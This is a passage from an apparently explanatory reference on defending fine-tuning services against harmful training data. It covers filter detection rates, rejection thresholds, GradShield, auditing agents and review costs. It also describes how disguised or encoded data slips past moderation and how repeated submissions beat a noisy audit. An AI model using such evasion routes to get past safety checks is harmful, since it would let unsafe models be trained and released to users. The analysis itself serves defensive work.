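Yang and colleagues also tested what happens when a filter catches most but not all of the harmful data. They ran five moderation tools on 1,500 harmful examples. OpenAI's moderation API caught 602 (40%), ShieldGemma 771 (51%), Llama Guard 2 860 (57%), WildGuard 1,075 (72%) and GPT-4o 1,108 (74%). They then retrained the models with the 392 examples that GPT-4o had missed added to each dataset.

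The table shows attack success rates averaged over the five datasets. The averages are this reference's own, calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | No harmful examples | 100 | 500 | 1,500 | The 392 that GPT-4o missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 4.1% | 35.5% | 59.9% | 62.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 2.0% | 34.8% | 55.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.3% | 1.6% | 49.5% | 58.1% | 18.2% |
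| Mistral 7B | 15.2% | 40.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 3.7% | 39.9% | 52.2% | 52.6% | 39.1% |

The same filter cut Llama 2 7B's rate by almost four fifths but Mistral's by only about a tenth. With Mistral, 100 harmful examples caused most of the rise that 1,500 did, so reducing the number from 1,500 to 392 made little difference.

For Gemma and Qwen, the 392 examples that GPT-4o missed did about as much damage as 100 randomly chosen ones. GPT-4o probably caught the most blatant examples and missed milder ones, which taught the models less about complying with harmful requests. The number of examples left after filtering can therefore overstate the danger when nobody has disguised the data.

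Choi and colleagues found a similar gap between the number of harmful examples and the damage. Their filter reduced a file's harmful fraction from 30% to about 18%, judging by its reported precision and detection rate. A model trained on the filtered file gave harmful responses 29.6% of the time. An unfiltered file with only 10% harmful data produced a worse model, which did so 35.2% of the time. The filter must have removed some of the most damaging examples, including some that the dataset labelled harmless. Lowering the threshold until the filter discarded more than half the file reduced the rate only modestly, to 26.3%.

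The results from Lu and colleagues are less encouraging. They varied the harmful fraction in files of 1,000 examples, so going from 30% harmful data to 5% is like using a filter that detects 83% of the harmful examples (250 of 300) and replacing those with harmless ones. Llama 3.1's attack success rate would fall only from 74.3% to 67.9%. By contrast, in the maths experiment by Ham and colleagues, filtering with a classifier trained on closely matching harmful data brought the rate below 2%.

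### Rejecting the whole file

A provider that rejects files doesn't need to find every harmful example. If a file has h harmful examples and the check catches each one independently, the chance of at least one correct flag is

1 − (1 − r)^h

If a file contains ten harmful examples and a check has a 50% chance of detecting each one independently, the chance that it flags at least one is 99.9%. The check would therefore almost certainly stop the file if one flag were enough for rejection, whereas using it to remove flagged examples would leave five harmful ones in the file on average.

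The same rule would stop nearly every harmless file too. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a file of 10,000 harmless examples gets ten false flags on average, and only about one in 22,000 such files gets none. For 99% of these files to pass, the false positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

The provider can instead allow some flags. If a harmless file gets ten false flags on average, about 0.7% of harmless files would get more than 18 by chance, so 18 is a reasonable limit. The table shows the share of files rejected under each rule, still assuming a 50% detection rate.

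| Harmful examples in a file of 10,000 | Reject on any flag | Reject on more than 18 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.995% | 0.7% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 16% |
| 20 | Over 99.99% | 64% |
| 50 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.9% |

The limit protects honest customers from rejection but lets through 84% of the files with ten harmful examples. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 90% would increase the share of those files rejected from 16% to 54%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would help more. Harmless files would then average one false flag, so the provider could reject any file with more than four flags and stop 79% of the files with ten harmful examples, even at the original detection rate. When a large file contains only a few harmful examples, avoiding false positives can matter more than catching every harmful example.

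Most published false positive rates for content classifiers are 1% or higher. At 1%, a harmless file of 10,000 examples would average 100 flags. A limit on flags that allowed about 99% of these harmless files would reject only about 3% of files the same size with ten harmful examples. The limit also has to suit the file's subject. At the rate OpenAI's moderation model flagged HelpSteer, a harmless file of 10,000 examples would get over 1,000 flags.

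Removing flagged examples from every file and rejecting files with too many flags works better than doing either alone. The provider rejects most files with dozens of harmful examples, but usually accepts a file with ten, about five of which remain after removal.

*GradShield* sets the limit by testing the trained model instead of counting flags. The provider first trains on the whole file and releases the model if it passes a safety test. If it fails, the provider scores each example by how far its gradient would push the model away from refusing a harmful test prompt. The provider then fits one or two bell curves to the scores, removes the examples above the point where the harmful group seems to begin, and trains again. If the new model is still unsafe, the provider removes more examples. If it is safe but performs the customer's task badly, the provider puts some back. The provider rejects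 the job only if repeated attempts fail.

One round of filtering was enough in almost all the tests, though files with a high proportion of harmful data could need one or two more. The paper's summary reports attack success rates consistently below 6%. Each round requires another training run, in addition to the first one on the whole file. *GradShield* also assumes that the safety test catches every unsafe model, and it explicitly excludes hidden triggers and encoded data.

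### When a check misses everything at once

The 99.9% figure depends on the check missing each example independently. If someone has disguised all ten harmful examples in the same way, a check that misses one will probably miss them all. Suppose a check catches every harmful example in half of the harmful files and none in the other half. Its average detection rate is still 50%, but the chance that it correctly flags at least one example in a harmful file falls from 99.9% to 50%. Removing the flagged examples still leaves an average of five harmful examples per file, but half of the files have none left and half still have all ten.

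More generally, if the check cannot recognise the disguise in a share q of harmful files, the chance of a correct flag is

(1 − q) × [1 − (1 − r)^h]

where r is now the detection rate in the other files. A larger harmful count cannot raise this above 1 − q.

OpenAI's moderation model caught 77% of openly harmful samples in one study but almost none of the encoded requests that Youstra and colleagues tested. Averaging the two rates gives about 39%, which describes neither kind of data. The average would also change if the tester included more encoded samples, even if the moderation model stayed the same. A provider therefore needs a separate detection rate for each kind of harmful data, and has to assume that the rate for a new way of disguising harmful data may be close to zero.

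### How many flagged jobs are malicious

At a 1% false positive rate, the auditing agent caught 56.2% of adversarial jobs with all its tools and 23.1% with the dataset alone. What a flag means also depends on how common malicious jobs are. If m is the share of jobs that are malicious and d is the share of those that the agent flags, then

share of flagged jobs that are malicious = (m × d) / [m × d + (1 − m) × f]

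Suppose 100 of 100,000 jobs are malicious. With all its tools, the agent would flag about 56 of them and 999 harmless jobs, so 5.3% of the flagged jobs would be malicious. With the dataset alone, it would flag 23 malicious jobs and 999 harmless ones, so 2.3% of the flagged jobs would be malicious.

One in 1,000 is only an assumption. Microsoft and OpenAI do not say in their safety documentation how many jobs are malicious, and the answer changes the result enormously:

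| Malicious jobs | Flags that are correct, all tools | Flags that are correct, dataset only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The 1% false positive rate is also only a rough estimate, because Egler and colleagues used only five different harmless jobs. If the true rate were 5%, only 1.1% of the flagged jobs in the all-tools example would be malicious. For half of the flags to be correct when one job in 1,000 is malicious, the rate would have to be about 0.056%, or one false alarm in 1,800 harmless jobs. To be 95% confident that an agent's rate was that low, a provider would have to audit about 5,300 different harmless jobs without a false alarm.

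### Review, repeated attempts and identity checks

With so many false alarms, automatic rejection would be unfair, and a provider would do better to have a person review flagged jobs. In the example of 100,000 jobs, reviewers would see 1,055 cases. At half an hour each, that is about 530 hours, or 9 hours for each malicious job found. If screening used the dataset alone, it would be 22 hours for each one. These figures assume that reviewers always decide correctly, which is optimistic when some of the data is encoded and about 18 of every 19 cases are harmless. Review also wouldn't catch the 44 malicious jobs that the agent didn't flag.

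If a rejection has no further consequences, a hostile customer can try again. At a detection rate of 56.2%, one attempt has a 44% chance of getting through. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises to 68% after two and 82% after three. At a detection rate of 23.1%, it is 95% after two. Resubmitting the same file might also work, because separate audits of one job often gave different scores. A provider can prevent this by keeping the highest score for each file and applying it to close copies.

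Closing an account after its first flag would stop some repeated attempts but would also punish honest customers who submit many jobs. At a 1% false positive rate, an honest customer with 20 jobs has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two flags reduces the chance of wrongly closing the account to 1.7%, but gives a hostile customer more attempts. Both figures assume that false alarms are independent, which is unlikely in practice. A customer who trains moderation models may trigger one with every file, so a reviewer should decide once whether that use is acceptable and record the decision for later jobs.

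Identity checks make it harder to return under a new name after a rejection, and they can also help reviewers decide where to look. Suppose that verified customers submit 90,000 of the 100,000 jobs but only 10 of the 100 malicious ones. With all its tools, the agent would flag about 150 jobs from unverified customers, a third of them malicious, and about 905 from verified customers, only five or six of them malicious. If the provider reviewed only the flagged jobs from unverified customers, it would find 90% of the malicious jobs that the agent flagged by reviewing 14% of the flagged jobs. These shares are invented, and a real provider would have to measure its own. It would also need to keep reviewing some flagged jobs from verified customers, because a hostile customer may pass an identity check or take over someone else's account.
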